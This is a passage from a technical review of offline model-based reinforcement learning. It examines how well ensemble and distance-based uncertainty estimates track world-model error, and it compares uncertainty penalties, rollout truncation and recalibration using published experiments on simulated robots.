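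The controller's training procedure comes from Li, Krause and Hutter's 2025 study, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, in which controllers with weak penalties failed under the real dynamics. According to the 2026 study, Li and colleagues also reported that a policy trained offline could outperform the policy that collected its data on real robots. This is encouraging evidence for the penalty outside simulation, but the comparison doesn't show whether shorter rollouts would have done as well.

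The 2026 study ran only in simulation, so it could not test the hardware result. Its researchers also had to rebuild the offline procedure, because the released code covered only online training and included no dataset. On their data, the released pretrained model predicted no better than always guessing the average state. This is weak evidence against the original result, because differences between the two datasets could explain it.

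## Measurements of how well uncertainty estimates track model error

Uncertainty penalties and uncertainty-triggered truncation both depend on an estimate u that is high where the model is wrong. The penalty's guarantee assumes an admissible estimate, but in practice researchers use the spread or disagreement of an ensemble instead. They can check how well this works in a simulator, which can compute the true next state for any simulated state and action.

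### Replaying exploitative rollouts in the simulator

Lu and colleagues ran two checks of this kind on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the first, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and compared its uncertainty with its actual error on datasets that other policies had collected with the same body. This shows whether the estimate responds to unfamiliar data, but recorded data don't contain the behaviour that an optimiser finds when it exploits a model. The second check was designed to produce that behaviour:

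1. They trained policies inside the model without a penalty.
2. They compared each policy's return in the model with its true return and kept the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. They ran those five policies in the model and recorded the uncertainty at every step.
4. They loaded each simulated state and action into the simulator and measured how far the model's next state was from the true one.

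The table gives rank correlations between uncertainty and error, averaged over all datasets for each body. A rank correlation is 1 if sorting the steps by uncertainty gives the same order as sorting them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
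|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Widest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence (M2AC) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

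The first four estimates are informative. If uncertainty and error were jointly normal, an estimate with a rank correlation of 0.82 would be higher for the step with the larger error in about 81 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. At 0.61 this would fall to about 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

On HalfCheetah, all four estimates lost about 0.2 on the exploitative rollouts, which a safeguard has to catch. On Hopper they lost almost nothing. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers still need estimates that detect the errors arising in offline model-based learning. Results from only two simulated bodies don't show which pattern is more typical.

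The leave-one-out estimate compares one network's prediction with the combined prediction of the others. On HalfCheetah it was unrelated to the model's error, so using it to discard the most uncertain quarter of rollouts, as M2AC does, would have discarded them almost at random. Lu and colleagues point out that its designers intended it for agents that start with much less data and keep collecting more.

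Truncation depends on whether an uncertainty estimate can pick out the steps with very large errors. To test this, Lu and colleagues labelled a step as a spike if its error was in the top 10, 5 or 1 per cent. For the top 1 per cent, a randomly chosen spike had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a randomly chosen ordinary step 93 per cent of the time. But because ordinary steps outnumber spikes by 99 to 1, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were spikes, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. For the top 10 per cent, the proportion was about 55 per cent. A threshold that catches most of the worst errors will therefore also stop many rollouts at steps that the model predicted reasonably well.

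### What a rank correlation leaves out

A rank correlation doesn't change if every estimate is ten times too small. Lu and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since methods rescale their penalties with λ. Their correlations therefore don't show whether any of the estimates is admissible, which depends on the estimates' size as well as their order.

The correlation also does not capture the ratios between estimates, which affect which plan an agent prefers. Suppose one plan has four steps, each with an ensemble standard deviation of 1, and another has a single step with a standard deviation of 3. With λ = 1, a standard-deviation penalty subtracts 4 from the first plan and 3 from the second, while a variance penalty subtracts 4 and 9. Both penalties rank the individual steps in the same order, but they rank the plans in opposite orders for any positive λ.

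The rank correlations of the standard deviation and the variance never differ by more than 0.02 in the table. Yet when Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings, the variance never performed well on Hopper but gave significant gains on HalfCheetah. They infer that the shape of the distribution may matter as much as calibration.

Their search still gives some support to choosing estimates by their correlation with model error. It selected the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of twelve datasets, and MOPO's widest spread on the other three. But the search also changed the rollout length, λ and the number of models, so we can't tell from the scores how much a better correlation helps.

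### Confidence far from the data

One check on an ensemble is whether its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. Lu and colleagues measured the distance from each simulated state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair, and found that uncertainty was a less reliable sign of large distances than of large errors. Some uncertainty estimates were low far from any data. This can happen when a neural network gives very different inputs nearly the same internal representation.

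Confidence in a prediction is a fault only if the prediction is wrong. In one Hopper rollout, the model was accurate in a stretch far from the data, but its error spiked in another stretch close to the data. Lu and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions in unfamiliar places may be part of why model-based methods work, because they let a policy learn beyond the recorded behaviour.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, use distance to the data as the uncertainty estimate itself. They join the state, the action and the predicted next state into one list of numbers, find a nearby recorded transition, and take

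u = log(distance + 1).

The uncertainty estimate u is 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 2.40 at a distance of 10. It needs no trained network, so it can't inherit a trained network's errors. It can replace ensemble uncertainty in a penalty or as a threshold for stopping rollouts. Qiao and colleagues report that it tracks model error more accurately than ensemble estimates and improves the D4RL scores of MOPO and an adapted version of MOReL.

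The two stretches in the Hopper rollout suggest that SUMO could catch a wrong prediction from a familiar state, because the predicted next state would be far from the recorded one. They also suggest that it would penalise accurate predictions in unfamiliar states, because it measures only distance. An agent that uses SUMO may therefore stay closer to its data than the model's errors require.

SUMO's penalty also has a scale problem because Qiao and colleagues divide u by its largest value, then multiply by the maximum reward and λ. If the largest distance among the samples rose from 10 to 100, the largest u would rise from 2.40 to 4.62, and every other penalty would shrink by almost half.

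### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement can only reveal errors that the networks don't share. In the position paper *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), from the group that developed MACURA, call epistemic uncertainty an expressive indicator of model error, "assuming sufficient model capacity".

Ensemble disagreement can miss errors caused by limited model capacity. Suppose the next state is always the square of the current one, and every model in the ensemble can represent only a straight line. With plenty of data spread evenly between 0 and 1, all the models learn the same best-fitting line, s − 1/6. At s = 0 they all predict about −0.17 when the true next state is 0, so their disagreement is zero despite the error. More data would not make them more accurate. In an ensemble of large networks, the same problem would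 arise with a feature that none of them can represent, such as the exact moment when a foot touches the ground.

The position paper illustrates the good case with a model whose uncertainty and error both rise outside the training data, but it reports no new calibration test. Its other evidence comes from agents that performed well, including one that learned to race a small unicycle robot with 11 minutes of real-world data and beat a conventional controller. That agent kept collecting data, which would have exposed some of the errors its ensemble missed. This is good evidence that an uncertainty-aware method can work on hardware, but it doesn't show how accurate the uncertainty estimates were.

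### Uncertainty that falls while the error grows

The tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper used models that predict joint angles and speeds directly. An agent that learns from camera images usually has a latent model, which compresses each image into an internal state and predicts the next state. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines the latent model in Dreamer, a widely used family of image-based agents. Two of the MACURA researchers co-wrote the paper, so its criticism of uncertainty estimates comes partly from people who advocate them.

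Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each, and added an ensemble of five networks to estimate uncertainty. To compare the model's internal states with the real simulator, they trained the model to translate each state into body positions. They then simulated 50 steps in the model and replayed the same actions in the simulator.

The error in body position grew along the rollouts, whether they began in familiar or unfamiliar states. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it began high and quickly fell to the same low level. The ensemble estimated the uncertainty of the next step reasonably well but did not track accumulated error.

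Berger and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the latent model pulls rollouts back towards states that the training data cover well. If a real robot stumbles in a way that the data hardly cover, the model may soon predict that it is running normally again. The networks make similar predictions about what a running robot does next, so the uncertainty is low even though the real robot is on the ground. In plots of the internal states, the rollouts converged on well-covered regions, whereas a conventional ensemble on HalfCheetah became unstable and highly uncertain. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

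The model also systematically overestimated rewards on simulated rollouts from 1,000 random starting states in each training run. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received new images along the way. The overestimation would be expected if the well-covered regions consist mostly of good behaviour, as they would in a trained agent's data.

Berger and colleagues chose the states with the highest uncertainty as the unfamiliar starts, so some of the later fall in uncertainty could be regression to the mean. A state that scored highest partly by chance tends to be followed by a more ordinary score. Regression to the mean can't explain why the error grew from familiar starts while the uncertainty stayed flat.

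Low uncertainty late in a rollout can also be consistent with the penalty's theory. Yu and colleagues' bound requires u to cover the error of each single step. If the model moves a fallen robot back to its feet, a penalty at that step can account for everything that follows. The rollouts from familiar starts are more troubling, because they went wrong without any clearly uncertain step to penalise. Berger and colleagues didn't train an agent with a penalty, so the size of the resulting harm is unknown. They hypothesise that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and that the latent model has to change.

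Adding up uncertainty along the rollout partly overcomes the limits of single-step estimates. The position paper by Frauenknecht and colleagues recommends one threshold for the uncertainty of a single step and another for the total. Their rollout method, Infoprop, combines the networks' predictions into one estimate, treats the remaining disagreement as noise that corrupts the simulated state, and adds up the information lost at each step. Unlike a single-step estimate, this total can't fall when a rollout returns to familiar states.

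Adding up uncertainty over a rollout helps less when the single-step uncertainty is flat. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the limit is 3, every rollout stops after 30 steps, which is the same as fixed truncation. The position paper leaves latent models as an open problem and cites *Biased Dreams* on how their behaviour differs.

### Accurate models that plan badly

Even a perfect estimate of one-step error might not identify the model that plans best. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a latent model that its developers tested on a simple task, TwoRoom. The agent is a point that must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. It plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal in the model's internal representation.

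Singh compared three trained models whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 attempts. Near goals were 25 recorded frames away, and far goals were 100.

| Model | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (Singh's corrected version) | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Original developers' release | 84% | 12% | 14% |
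| Least accurate (Singh's earlier version) | 78% | 54% | 80% |

More accurate models succeeded more often on near goals, but on far goals the least accurate model did best by a wide margin, and the two more accurate models finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random. Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would have given a success rate of 26 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the best model.

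The result is a reason for caution about using one-step error as a target, though it comes from one toy task and one training run per model. The far goals were also unusual because they came from recorded attempts that ran out of time, and the policy that collected the data had solved only 1.5 per cent of those attempts. In another experiment in the same paper, the model did 39 percentage points better on goals in the agent's own room than on goals in the other room, but the advantage disappeared with a different model. The reversal for far goals might also depend on the particular models.

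The experiment compared whole models and didn't test an uncertainty estimate. A penalty is used to compare steps within one model, and one-step error could still be useful for that. But planning over a long distance depends on whether the model's errors push a plan off course, which their average size doesn't measure.

Singh also found that the measured error can be wrong. One model's error on held-out data was 4.60 with the network in evaluation mode, the usual setting for testing, but 0.015 in training mode. The cause was a normalisation layer with badly estimated statistics. Correcting those statistics, without changing the trained weights, reduced the evaluation error to 0.009. A designer who used the 4.60 figure to set a rollout length or check an uncertainty estimate would have distrusted an accurate model.

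### Recalibration on held-out data

If an uncertainty estimate is wrong in a consistent way, held-out data can correct it. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They call a model calibrated if events it gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time. A calibrated model can still be useless, for example by predicting the same average outcome in every state, so its predictions also need to be as definite as the data allow.

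Researchers can recalibrate a model by setting aside some recorded transitions and checking how often the true outcome falls below each percentile the model predicts. If only 60 per cent of outcomes fall below the predicted 80th percentile, a small extra model learns to correct 80 per cent to 60 per cent, and it learns a similar correction for every other probability. The agent then plans with the corrected predictions. An agent that keeps collecting data can repeat the correction as it learns.

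In one test, the agent ordered stock for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, planning five days ahead. Recalibration cut the share of unmet demand from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent, while waste rose from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent. The combined cost fell by 18 per cent, from 20,506 units to 16,793, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 14 per cent. On simulated robots, the recalibrated agent did at least as well as the original on all three tasks and learned much faster on HalfCheetah.

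These agents had no uncertainty penalty, and the robot agents gathered new data throughout. The results show that better probabilities can improve planning, but they do not show that recalibration makes a penalty safe offline. An offline agent can recalibrate only on states that the recorded policy visited, and its errors matter most in other states.

Recalibration also applies the same correction to every state, so it can miss errors that cancel out on average. Suppose the model's 80 per cent ranges contain the true outcome 95 per cent of the time on familiar steps and 65 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds are equally common in the held-out data, the average is 80 per cent, and recalibration changes nothing. Malik and colleagues add that a model with poor probabilities may still work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

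### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

Uncertainty estimates can be miscalibrated in scale or in ranking. A scale error makes every estimate u too large or too small by the same factor. A ranking error gives a higher estimate to a step where the model is more accurate than to one where it is less accurate. The effects of a scale error follow exactly from how the methods use u, and existing experiments test some of them. The analysis of ranking errors relies mostly on argument.

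The penalty subtracts λu, so halving u has the same effect as halving λ. Experiments that vary λ therefore also show the effect of errors in the scale of u. Li, Krause and Hutter's controllers for the ANYmal D robot worked with a weight of 1.0 and failed with 0.5, so they would also have failed at 1.0 if the uncertainty estimates had been half as large. NEUBAY's scores fell when the penalty became too heavy, as they would if u were greatly overestimated.

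When rollouts are truncated at a fixed threshold, an understated u lets them continue past errors that should have stopped them, while an overstated u stops them early and shortens the agent's planning horizon. An agent that counts nothing after the stop can then miss a later harm, as the 10-step planner did in the four-plan example, and one that bootstraps relies more heavily on its value function, as NEUBAY did when its scores collapsed under the strictest threshold.

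Both methods can compensate for a scale error in the uncertainty estimate u. The automatic rule of Lu and colleagues adjusts λ to correct for it. The thresholds of NEUBAY, MACURA and TATU scale with u, so every rollout stops at the same step as it would without the error.

A threshold on single-step uncertainty can work with less accurate estimates than a penalty needs, because the estimates can rank steps correctly but get the proportions wrong. Suppose the model's true error is 1 on familiar steps and 10 on unfamiliar ones, and the estimates are 1 and 2. A threshold at the highest recorded uncertainty, 1, stops rollouts exactly where it should. A penalty needs λ = 5 to subtract 10 on the unfamiliar steps, but it then subtracts 5 on every familiar step, which is five times too much. Ensembles that become overconfident away from their data would produce estimates like these. A threshold on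 accumulated uncertainty loses this advantage because it adds the estimates up.

Neither an uncertainty penalty nor an uncertainty threshold for stopping rollouts can correct an estimate that ranks steps in the wrong order. If the model is less accurate on unfamiliar steps, but the estimate is 3 on familiar steps and 2 on unfamiliar ones, the penalty is larger on the familiar steps for every weight λ, and any threshold that stops rollouts at the unfamiliar steps also stops them at the familiar ones.

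| Error in the estimate | Uncertainty penalty | Single-step cut at a quantile of recorded uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Too small everywhere by one factor | Allows exploitation until λ rises by that factor | Same cuts as before |
| Too large everywhere by one factor | Rules out good options until λ falls by that factor | Same cuts as before |
| Right order, wrong proportions | No λ suits every step | Same cuts as before |
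| Wrong order | No λ corrects it | No threshold corrects it |

Ranking errors are thus the more serious kind. They are common even in the best estimates, whose rank correlations in the replay test were 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.79 on Hopper. It is less clear how much they reduce an agent's return. NEUBAY scored lower with smaller ensembles, which presumably rank steps less accurately, but fewer models also give the agent fewer possible worlds to learn from. A cleaner experiment would scramble the order of the true model errors by known amounts and train an agent on each version.

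The replay test may also understate the problem. Its policies were trained without a penalty, so they sought out places where the model overstated reward but had no reason to prefer places where u was too low. An agent that maximises r − λu does have a reason, so among many plans with similar true values, it tends to pick the one whose errors the estimate misses. The correlation could therefore be lower on a penalised agent's own rollouts than in the replay test, though Lu and colleagues didn't measure this.

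### A fixed length is also an estimate

Fixed truncation uses no uncertainty estimate, so these errors don't affect it. But choosing the length still means estimating where the model stops being reliable, so the number of steps takes the place of u. A limit of ten steps treats the model as equally reliable on all ten steps in every state, and as useless from the eleventh step on.

How well step count substitutes for an uncertainty estimate depends on the model. In the rollouts that Lu and colleagues measured, the typical error rose with the number of steps, so step count gives some indication of the error. But because the errors came in spikes, a fixed limit on steps can't distinguish a rollout that has just become inaccurate from one that is still accurate.

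For latent models, the number of rollout steps may track error better than ensemble uncertainty does. In the rollouts of Berger and colleagues, error grew with the number of steps while the ensemble's uncertainty stayed low or fell. This is an argument for limiting rollout length when an agent learns from images, but it isn't a test of agents trained that way. Measuring multi-step prediction error on held-out recordings gives a first guess at the right limit, but only for behaviour like that in the recordings.

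A fixed limit avoids one problem with uncertainty estimates, which is that the agent can find states where the estimate is too low. Within the limit, though, nothing discourages the agent from heading for the states where the model is most wrong. In the four-plan example, the agent chose the Model error plan at every horizon once the false reward was moved to the first ten steps.
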